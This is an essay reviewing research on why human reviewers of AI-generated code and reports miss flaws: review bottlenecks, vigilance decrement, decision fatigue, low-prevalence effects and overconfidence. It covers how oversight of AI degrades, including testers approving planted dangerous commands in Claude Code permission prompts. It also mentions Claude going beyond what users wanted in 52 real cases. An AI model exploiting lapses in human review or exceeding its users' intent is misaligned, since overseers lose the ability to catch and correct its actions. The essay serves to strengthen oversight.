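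The remaining reviews contained less visible work. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and met the extra demand with quick approvals. For the short notes, halving the best review time to 6.2 minutes would raise escapes from 0.85% to 2.9%, and with twice as many notes, almost seven times as many flawed ones would go out.

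He and colleagues found that the share of changes developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. Automated reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end, may have caught what people missed, or the changes people approved without close review may have been the safe ones. Reversals are also a coarse measure, since many flaws never lead to one. And a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

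### Review as a bottleneck

The largest dataset suggests that reviews become slower more than they become lighter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, assuming that they would otherwise have followed similar paths. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, AI agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and changes submitted by 23%. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

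*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports figures from a November update covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Lines of code rose 44% and submitted changes rose 35.7%. Finished tasks rose 13.7%, a borderline result slightly above the limit in the August version. The time from submitting a change to approval rose 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

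Both versions support calling review a bottleneck in the sense that much of the extra code doesn't turn into finished work and reviews take longer. Hiring more reviewers may not relieve it quickly, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that gains in coding shrink before release because human work holds up the later stages. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI output is a poor substitute for scarce human time. This result covers human work in general, so review may not be the only cause.

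Woodruff had written days earlier that most overloaded teams end up rubber-stamping changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. Comments per change had risen 38.6%, and bug reports had not changed significantly. The correction was fair for the typical firm in the data, but the figures don't establish that reviewers read more carefully, because worse code would draw more comments even if reviewers read exactly as before. A review that takes two days from first comment to approval may include twenty minutes of reading, with the author revising the code the rest of the time.

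The average can also hide a split between changes that get a thorough review and changes that get none. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average number of human comments per change rose after the order to double output, while fewer changes received a review with a comment. Some of those comments may have been authors answering automated reviewers, but the pattern also fits reviewers concentrating on a few changes and approving the rest.

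Volume and waiting time do not measure how thoroughly reviewers read. Volume shows how much there is to review, and waiting time depends heavily on how close reviewers are to full capacity. Suppose short notes arrive at random, one every 11.1 minutes on average, and a single reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and a note waits 45 minutes on average before its review starts. Cutting each review to just under nine minutes reduces the average wait to 18 minutes. A manager watching the queue would see waiting time fall by 60% but would not see the share of notes going out with a flaw rise from 1.4% to 1.7%.

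## How review declines over a long session

Reviewers with plenty of time may still check the fiftieth output less carefully than the first. Anthropic reported such a decline in August 2026, in the experiment behind its decision to replace Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and had them work in a test environment, approving or refusing permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those that testers refused.

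Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. But most of the misses had little to do with the length of the session. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved.

Many ordinary users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see and have also arranged to see fewer of them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so nobody was reviewing the commands in those sessions even at the start.

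### How far to trust the experiment

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Some may not have recognised a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

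Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favorable to the automated check, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. These doubts probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often users at work would refuse.

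The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command appeared after a set time, for example, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands throughout a session and careless ones refuse 5%. A group with 60% careful testers would then refuse 17%, and a group of only careless testers would refuse 5%, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Randomizing the number of prompts each tester sees before the dangerous command would rule this out.

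### Three ways for review to get worse

If individual testers did get worse, they may have needed less evidence before answering (a lower threshold in the drift diffusion model) or gathered evidence more slowly (a lower drift rate). They may also have sometimes approved outputs without reading them. Psychologists call this a lapse, and the standard model leaves it out.

The table below starts with a reviewer whose drift rate and noise are both 1 and whose boundaries are 2 apart. Half of the outputs contain a flaw, and unread approvals take no decision time. Each change is just large enough to cut the share of flawed outputs the reviewer catches from 88% to 73%.

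| Change during the session | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Both thresholds halved | 73% | 27% | 0.23 |
| Approval threshold cut by 40% | 73% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Drift rate halved | 73% | 27% | 0.92 |
| 17% of outputs approved unread | 73% | 10% | 0.63 |

Reviewers take longer over each output when their drift rate falls, and less time on average when their thresholds fall or they lapse. Lowering only the approval threshold affects average review time in almost the same way as lapses do, so a researcher needs the individual decision times to tell the two apart. Lapses add a cluster of near-instant approvals to reviews of normal length, whereas a lower approval threshold makes reviews shorter in general.

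It also helps to vary how obvious the flaws are. A reviewer with a low approval threshold still catches most blatant flaws, because the evidence against the output builds up quickly, while one who isn't reading misses blatant and subtle flaws equally often. Researchers therefore plot how often people report a target against how obvious it is, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. Growing reluctance to report targets moves the curve sideways, and a poorer ability to tell targets from non-targets makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people miss even some of the most obvious targets.

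Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, fitted a model of this kind:

chance of reporting a target = (1 − L) Φ[(x − h) / τ] + L g

Here L is the lapse rate, x is the strength of the evidence on display, h is the cutoff above which the person reports a target, and τ is the noise in their judgment. Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below the value in brackets, and g is the chance that they report a target during a lapse, when they are guessing. Fitting the model to the start and end of a session shows which of L, h, τ and g has changed.

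Testers refused 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic's published figures can't show whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) or more reluctant to refuse (a change in bias), because all the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the figures leave out how often testers refused harmless ones. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the general point that a detection rate alone can't separate the two. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their sensitivity (d′) had fallen from 0.93 to 0.24. If they refused only 0.5%, their sensitivity was unchanged and they had become more reluctant to refuse. If they had simply stopped reading about 70% of prompts, they would have refused 0.9% of the harmless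 ones.

### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists have studied a similar decline, the vigilance decrement, for more than 75 years. Norman Mackworth began this work during the Second World War, after noticing that radar operators detected less the longer they were on watch, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025). In his laboratory test, people watched a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

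Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Interrupting reviewers may therefore help more than telling them to concentrate.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether people become worse at recognising targets during a long session or just more reluctant to report them. A 1977 review by John Swets found that reluctance often accounted for the whole decline in detections. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to recognise targets, fell in most of them. Klein and Feltmate explain that such falls can be an artefact. When people make almost no false alarms to begin with, growing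 reluctance can reduce only their hits, which lowers d′, the measure of sensitivity, even if they recognise targets as well as before.

Studies that fit whole curves avoid much of this problem. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence of greater reluctance, more lapses and lower sensitivity in 99 young adults. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people. They chose noisy images and a pace of 40 decisions a minute because these conditions should reduce sensitivity. Reluctance and lapses increased again, but they found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not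 declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to reluctance.

Gyles and colleagues used a task closer to checking figures. They asked 200 people to imagine monitoring a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, clustered around 490 for normal activity and around 510 for malicious activity. Participants pressed a key if the numbers looked malicious, as one display in five was. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%. Participants also became slightly better at judging the numbers, and their cutoff for calling them malicious barely moved. The better judgment largely offset the extra lapses, so the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Response times stayed at about 0.82 seconds.

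The decline may have been small partly because Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people who did little better than guess in at least one four-minute block, some of whom may have given up midway. They also cite another experiment with digits in which the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. At most 2% of the displays in that experiment were targets, which may explain much of the difference.

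These experiments are better evidence of the kind of decline to expect in review than of its size. A permission prompt usually stays on screen until it is answered, so a reviewer who looks away briefly can still read it, while participants in a vigilance task who look away miss the target. But a reviewer can also click "approve" during a lapse without reading the prompt.

### Decision fatigue

A separate line of research is about decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. It grew out of a theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, which has not held up well. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, recounts that researchers in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, failed to reproduce the depletion effect. Dang objects that their tiring task lacked features of the original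 and may not have been tiring enough.

In *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020) used a more demanding task in four studies with 686 people. On one day, participants kept two running counts of symbols for 5 to 20 minutes, while the computer adjusted the difficulty to keep the task hard. On another day, they watched a five-minute wildlife video. After each task, they named the colours of words that sometimes spelled a different colour. After the hard task, they needed less evidence before answering (a lower decision threshold), but they did not accumulate evidence more slowly (a lower drift rate).

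This is the most direct support for the idea that tired people settle for less evidence. However, Lin and colleagues' model has no separate lapse rate, so some quick answers given without looking could make the threshold seem lower than it was. The decisions also took less than two seconds, much less than it takes to read a report.

The best-known evidence from working life comes from Israeli parole hearings. According to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026), prisoners whose cases came up early in the day were more likely to get a favourable decision, and the rate recovered after the judges' lunch break. The usual interpretation is that tired judges fall back on refusing parole, the easier and safer choice.

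Critics replied that the effect was probably overestimated, and the order of cases is one possible reason. If prisoners without a lawyer usually lose and usually come last before a break, approvals would fall before each break and recover afterwards, however alert the judges were. The same would happen if granting parole took longer than refusing it and judges avoided starting long cases just before lunch. The original researchers thought the order was plausibly random. Later studies of judges have had mixed results.

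*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a better comparison, from a Swedish medical helpline where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside others who had just started, and callers reached either group more or less at random. On average, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the others. Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data.

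In 9,648 calls, nurses who had worked longer that day gave urgency ratings only 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.002 to 0.102). They were also not clearly more likely to choose their usual rating for that kind of problem. Comparisons of calls before and after breaks showed no sign of decision fatigue either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely with no effect than with an effect in the predicted direction.

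A researcher could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from the same records. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of calls at 8 a.m., 19% at 6 p.m. and 21% at midnight. People who call at midnight probably have different problems from people who call in the morning, so this increase could be mistaken for decision fatigue. The same problem applies to studies in which doctors prescribe more antibiotics or opioids later in the day.

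An analysis of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, included in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026), points towards fatigue. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. But analysts may leave the companies they know least until last, which would make later forecasts worse without any fatigue. The Swedish study is smaller but deals with this problem much better.

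The helpline results don't rule out a decline in review. Andersson and colleagues measured whether the nurses' ratings shifted, but not whether they made more mistakes. It is also hard for a nurse to handle a call without listening, because the caller answers questions and expects a reply, whereas a reviewer can approve a report without opening it.

The decline in detecting rare targets is the best supported of these effects, and its most likely causes are reluctance and lapses. Preregistered studies support the claim that people are less cautious after hard mental work, but only for very quick choices. The evidence does not support a general rule that several hours of decisions make a professional's judgment worse, so a firm that limits shifts to protect review quality may be addressing the wrong cause.

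### Tiredness, habit and learning

Reviewers who approve more and more prompts may be tired. They may also have formed a habit of pressing the key as soon as they see a prompt, or learned that prompts are usually harmless and decided that reading them isn't worth the time. Tiredness should fade with rest, but the habit or the decision should still affect them the next morning.

Reviewers can stop reading prompts because of what they have learned from earlier ones, even if they aren't tired. Suppose a reviewer starts out believing that one prompt in ten is dangerous, and is about as sure of this as if they had seen ten prompts and one had been dangerous. After 50 harmless prompts, their estimate falls to 1 in 60. If reading a prompt properly takes half a minute and always reveals the danger, and a wrong approval takes 30 minutes to fix, then 1 in 60 is also the break-even rate. After any more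 harmless prompts, the reviewer saves time on average by approving without reading.

Vigilance research provides some support for this explanation. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 studies that suggested people begin a session expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Claude Code users' practice of writing rules to avoid prompts also seems more like a result of learning than of tiredness, since writing a rule is a deliberate choice that applies to later sessions too.

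Motivation also affects how much performance declines. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), people did an 18-minute task with or without regular feedback. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe other experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. These results are evidence against the simple view that time on the task uses up a fixed supply of attention. They don't rule out tiredness, because motivated people may push through it. People can also learn from feedback that they are missing targets, which would correct a mistaken belief that there are none.

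To separate tiredness, habit and learning, researchers could show testers 50 harmless prompts followed by a dangerous command, and vary at random what happens just before the command:

- One group carries straight on.
- Another rests for fifteen minutes. If tiredness caused the decline, these testers should refuse more often.
- A third group gets prompts with a new layout and different keys but the same information, which should disrupt a habit.
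- A fourth hears that a different agent, which proposes dangerous commands more often, has taken over. This should reverse the effect of learning.

Another group would see the dangerous command after only five prompts, to confirm that refusals decline over the session. The remedies could overlap, since a rest may also interrupt a habit and an unfamiliar prompt may look like a warning. The researchers should therefore record reading times and refusals of harmless prompts throughout, and ask the testers afterwards how many prompts they thought were dangerous.

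With one dangerous command per tester, each group would need about 105 people for an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery from 5% to 17%. That is 525 testers in all, half as many as Anthropic hired. Detecting a recovery to 11% would take about 320 people per group, or 1,600 in all.

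## Why rare flaws are missed more often

After a long run of harmless prompts, a reviewer can come to believe that reading them isn't worth the time. But even people who are still looking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For a reviewer, the targets are flaws, and prevalence is how often they occur in the items the reviewer sees.

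Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a later experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, untrained people looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 threats were in 1,000 bags.

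*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

A particular kind of target can also be rare when targets overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-scanning game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees wrong totals might catch them but miss a rarer flaw, such as an invented court case.

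### A stricter standard and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people need an item to look more suspicious before they call it a target, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. The point at which they give up is called the quitting threshold. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study that separated these two effects when targets were present 10% of the time. In 76% of misses, people had never looked at the target. In the rest, they had looked at it and taken it for something harmless.

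The stricter standard needn't be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 2, and evidence of a flaw averages 0 for sound outputs and 2 for flawed ones. If p is the prevalence, the reviewer gives the most correct verdicts by flagging an output only when the evidence exceeds

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The cutoff rises as flaws become rarer, and most flaws eventually fall below it.

| Prevalence | Flaws missed | Sound outputs flagged | Wrong verdicts overall |
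|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 38% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 7% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 1% |

At 1% prevalence this reviewer is right 99% of the time but catches only one flaw in ten. The rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the best cutoff at 10% prevalence is the one in the 50% row, and the reviewer misses 16% of flaws instead of 54%. A manager who scores reviewers on correct verdicts therefore rewards a cutoff that misses most rare flaws.

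Reviewers can also be sensible to stop searching sooner when flaws are rare, because a long search is less often worth the time, as in the earlier example of short notes.

### Learning when to give up

A reviewer has to learn when to stop looking for flaws. In a model by Chun and Wolfe, people searching for a target learn this by trial and error. After correctly answering that there is no target, they search a little less next time, and after learning that they missed one, they search much more.

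Suppose each correct "no target" shortens the search by one step and each miss lengthens it by twenty. Ignoring false alarms, the search settles where the two balance:

prevalence × miss rate × 20 = (1 − prevalence) × 1

The miss rate is then 5% at 50% prevalence, 45% at 10%, and 95% at 5%. People in the 2005 experiment did better at very low prevalence, missing 30% at 1%, so the steps can't be that rigid. But the model does explain why people become careless when most of the feedback they get is that there was nothing to find.

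The model also requires someone to tell people when they miss a target, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Under the model, searches could only get shorter without that feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) suspected that people instead decide when to stop searching by how long it takes to find the targets they do find (*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*).

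Testing this required making targets quicker to find without changing how the images looked. Thirty-eight students searched a screen of 24 small, dim Cs for one with a gap at the top, without being told whether their answers were right. At first, none of the Cs was a target. On half of the trials, after a delay of two seconds in one block and four in the other, the computer used an eye tracker to make a target appear while the student's eyes were moving, close to where they were about to land.

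Students found targets about 1.85 seconds sooner in the two-second block. When there was no target, they also gave up about 0.65 seconds sooner, although those screens were the same in both blocks. This estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.34 seconds), and the change is small compared with searches that lasted nine or ten seconds. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues changed how much finding times varied but kept their average the same, and this didn't affect when people quit.

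If reviewers learn in the same way, they decide how long to look for flaws based on how long it took to find earlier ones. Someone who has caught a dozen misspelled names within a minute each may stop long before they would have noticed a faulty assumption. They don't learn that they stopped too early, because a flaw they miss doesn't change their sense of how long flaws take to find.

### Is it really about quitting?

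If people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too soon, rarity should matter less when they can't stop. Becker and colleagues tested this in 2024 experiments with 193 people online. Some searched a series of still displays. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the target, with no way to end the search. Targets appeared in 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. People watching the moving shapes found fewer targets overall, but rarity reduced their detection rate about as much as it did for people searching still displays.

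In a second experiment, people looked for two targets at once, one appearing 10% of the time and the other 40%. They still missed the rarer one more often. Quitting early can't explain that difference, because a person who quits stops looking for both.

Becker and colleagues suggest instead that rarity raises an activation threshold. On this account, people roughly score every item by how much it resembles the target, and look closely only at items that score above the threshold. The rarer the target, the higher the threshold. A reviewer could then spend the full time on a report and still miss a rare flaw because it never looked odd enough to check, and nobody could detect the problem from a log of review times.

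People who answer faster and miss more targets haven't necessarily searched less. In *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) had people look for a small upright bar among small tilted ones, and added a large, conspicuous bar to some displays. When the large bar was tilted, people said "no target" sooner and missed more targets. When it was upright, they took longer to say "no target", and in one of two experiments they missed fewer. If a conspicuous bar simply made people quit sooner, it should have shortened the search in both cases. The results fit the drift diffusion model better, with the bar supplying a burst of evidence for one answer or the other.

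A newer explanation is that people's minds wander when nothing happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter that appeared in 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical model comparisons, adding prevalence did little to improve a model that already included mind wandering.

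That would mean much of the effect comes from lapses in attention, like those that build up over a long session. But Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect. In their data, people answered "no target" faster when targets were rare but slower when their minds were wandering, so mind wandering can't explain the faster searches. In one analysis, prevalence also had a clear effect on misses independently of mind wandering. And the experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so it can't show how many misses the wandering caused.

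Haste is a weaker explanation for these misses. Some researchers proposed that people see the target but press the wrong key too quickly, but *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that this has not worked as a general explanation.

### When people see more flaws instead of fewer

Some experiments have found that people apply a looser standard, not a stricter one, as examples of a category become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the in-between dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

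Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari, thought feedback might explain the contradiction, since people in the dot experiment had never learned whether they were right. They had the same people do the task with and without feedback, and dropped the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without warning. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more lenient when they got none. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

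The likely reason is that feedback changes what people notice. Someone without feedback notices only that they are saying "blue" less often, suspects they have become too strict, and starts saying it more readily. Someone with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, and becomes stricter. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the feedback task first did not widen the category afterwards, seemingly because they remembered that targets were rare.

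Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared visual search at 80% and 20% target prevalence. The 106 people given feedback missed more targets when targets were rarer. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable rise in misses, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer.

Feedback doesn't fully explain why rare targets are missed, though. People in Dewis and colleagues' experiment missed targets more often when targets were rare, even without feedback, and so did those who watched the drifting shapes. People's beliefs about prevalence may matter more than feedback. Someone who knows that targets are rare, whether from feedback, instructions or long practice, has no reason to think they have been too strict. But this doesn't explain every result either. Lyu and colleagues mention a study in which fingerprint examiners became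 stricter with feedback but didn't change without it.

Reviewers of AI work hear more about their false alarms than about the flaws they miss. A code author will usually object to a mistaken complaint the same day, whereas a missed flaw may surface months later or never. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, reviewers who hear mainly about false alarms should become stricter about what they flag. As serious flaws become rare, a reviewer who gets no feedback might instead start flagging trivial points. This would not make up for the missed flaws, because counting more things as flaws affects only the work the reviewer has looked at.

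### Cancerous cells and the models trained to find them

The study closest to AI work concerns people who label training data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of each block of images was cancerous, and after practice they got no feedback. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

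Companies that buy labels often collect several for each image and go with the majority. At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven missed even more cells than the average student did. If each person is right with probability r, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

which is lower than r whenever r is below one half. With r at 48.9%, a vote of three would miss 51.7% and a vote of seven 52.4%. The loss is small, but buying six more opinions ought to bring a gain. In the blocks with 25% or more cancerous cells, where individuals missed fewer than half, voting did reduce misses.

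This problem is specific to majority voting. When a single objection is enough to send work back, as in many code reviews, adding a reviewer can raise the miss rate only if the others check less carefully as a result.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which the app revealed after each response and used for the scoring. The rest stood for the unlabelled images that a customer would want labelled, and 20% of these were always cancerous. Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. The 290 participants made these errors on the unlabelled images:

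| Cancerous share of feedback images | Form of answer | People | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes or no | 75 | about 35–40% | about 10–15% |
| 20% | Probability | 75 | about 35–40% | about 10–15% |
| 50% | Yes or no | 67 | fewer than with 20% | more than with 20% |
| 50% | Probability | 73 | fewer than with 20% | more than with 20% |

With balanced feedback, misses and false alarms were much closer, whichever way people answered. So the feedback images changed how people judged the other images, which had stayed the same. But balanced feedback also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the feedback or simply to seeing more cancer. In 2026 experiments by Becker and colleagues, mixing known targets into a search reduced misses, much as planted flaws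 might in review. Those results point to perceived prevalence as the explanation.

Reporting probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers did not help individuals much, but it helped when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers. With 20% feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. The averages were still too low. In one set, Epping and colleagues averaged probabilities they had already adjusted for each person, yet about three quarters of the images with average probabilities of cancer between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The group had picked up the signs of cancer, but a 50% cutoff discarded that information.

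They corrected this by recalibration, which converts each probability into odds and adjusts the logarithm:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

The values of α and β come from the feedback images, whose answers are known. After each person's answers and then the group average were recalibrated, the labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. In 1,000 images with 200 cancerous cells, that is 18 misses, compared with 56 from combined yes-or-no answers, and at most 24 false alarms.

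Recalibrating each person's answers separately had increased misses to 58%. The cutoff formula above may explain why. Missing about 37% with about 12% false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 1.5, and at 20% prevalence a person with that sensitivity gives the most correct verdicts by missing 58%. Because most cells are healthy, one person's calibrated probability that a doubtful cell is diseased is often below one half, and it takes several people's answers to raise it above that.

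Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on the labels and tested them on new images with known answers. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' errors. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in their labels. Networks trained on probabilities missed fewer, and those trained on recalibrated labels missed the fewest in that feedback condition. Balanced feedback also led to networks with fewer misses and slightly more false alarms. However, every network's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels.

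### From images to reports and code

The low-prevalence effect suggests that as an AI becomes more reliable, reviewers are more likely to miss each flaw that remains. The total number of missed flaws can still fall. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per hundred images at 50% prevalence (7% of 50) and 0.3 at 1% prevalence (30% of 1). They were over four times as likely to miss each target at the lower prevalence, but there were one-fiftieth as many targets. A more reliable AI leads to more missed flaws in total only if the reviewers' miss rate rises by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls.

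The evidence for the effect is broad but almost entirely visual. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists letters, luggage, mammograms, skin lesions, moving displays and road hazards. The written proposals in Levari and colleagues' work are the closest to a report, and people who judged them without feedback became more willing to flag them.

Some parts of this explanation should apply to text better than others. A contract reviewer has the same incentives as a baggage screener to adopt a stricter standard and search for less time, because the arithmetic behind them applies to any kind of evidence. A reviewer's mind can also wander at least as easily over a dull report as over a screen of letters. It is less clear that the activation threshold applies, because it depends on taking in a whole display at a glance. A reader skimming for odd passages may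 do something similar, but a wrong figure looks just like a right one until someone opens the source, and a missing safety check leaves nothing in the code to notice.

Reviewers of text also have help that people searching images usually lack. Code reviewers can run tests, and a report may link to its sources. The rarity of a flaw should matter little for mechanical checks that the reviewer always makes, and most where the reviewer has to decide whether to check something.

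A direct test would put the same flawed reports into two streams, one in which 30% of reports have a flaw and one in which 3% do. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 45%, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 160 flawed reports in each stream. The 3% stream would need some 5,300 reports in total, or nearly 900 hours of reading at ten minutes each. Searching an image takes seconds, which is probably a major reason the evidence comes from images.

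The prediction is plausible for text and code, but the size of the effect is unknown until someone runs such a test. Even a moderate effect would distort reviewers' picture of how reliable the AI is. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of flaws that reviewers miss rises from 30% to 50%. Reviewers would go from catching seven flaws per hundred outputs to catching one, so the error rate would seem to have fallen by a factor of seven when it actually fell by a factor of five.

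## How confidence in the AI shortens review

A reviewer who overestimates how much the AI has improved will spend too little time on the next output. When a reviewer stops also depends on how confident they are in their own ability to find flaws, and on how sure they are of their verdict, which they grow surer of as they read.

### Three kinds of confidence

Being confident in the AI means believing that its error rate is low. In the short-note example built on Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes that 10% of notes contain a flaw should spend 12.3 minutes checking each note, while one who believes that only 1% do should spend 0.8 minutes.

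Confidence in one's own skill can lengthen or shorten a review. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on automated aids when they trusted their own judgment more. But people who overrate their skill may stop too soon once they start checking. Suppose the reviewer of short notes thinks a flaw takes 2.5 minutes to find when it takes 5. At a 10% error rate, they stop after 7.9 minutes, and 2.1% of notes go out with a flaw instead of 0.85%. At a 1% error rate, the same mistake makes them check for longer than they should, because they overestimate how much the checking will find.

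Confidence in the verdict combines the other two with whatever the reviewer has found so far. It corresponds to the running total in Wald's test, so a reviewer who started from the AI's true error rate and knows how strong the evidence from a clean search is can rightly stop when sure enough. A reviewer who starts from too low a rate can feel sure enough before opening the file, like the one in the earlier example who approved a brief without checking it.

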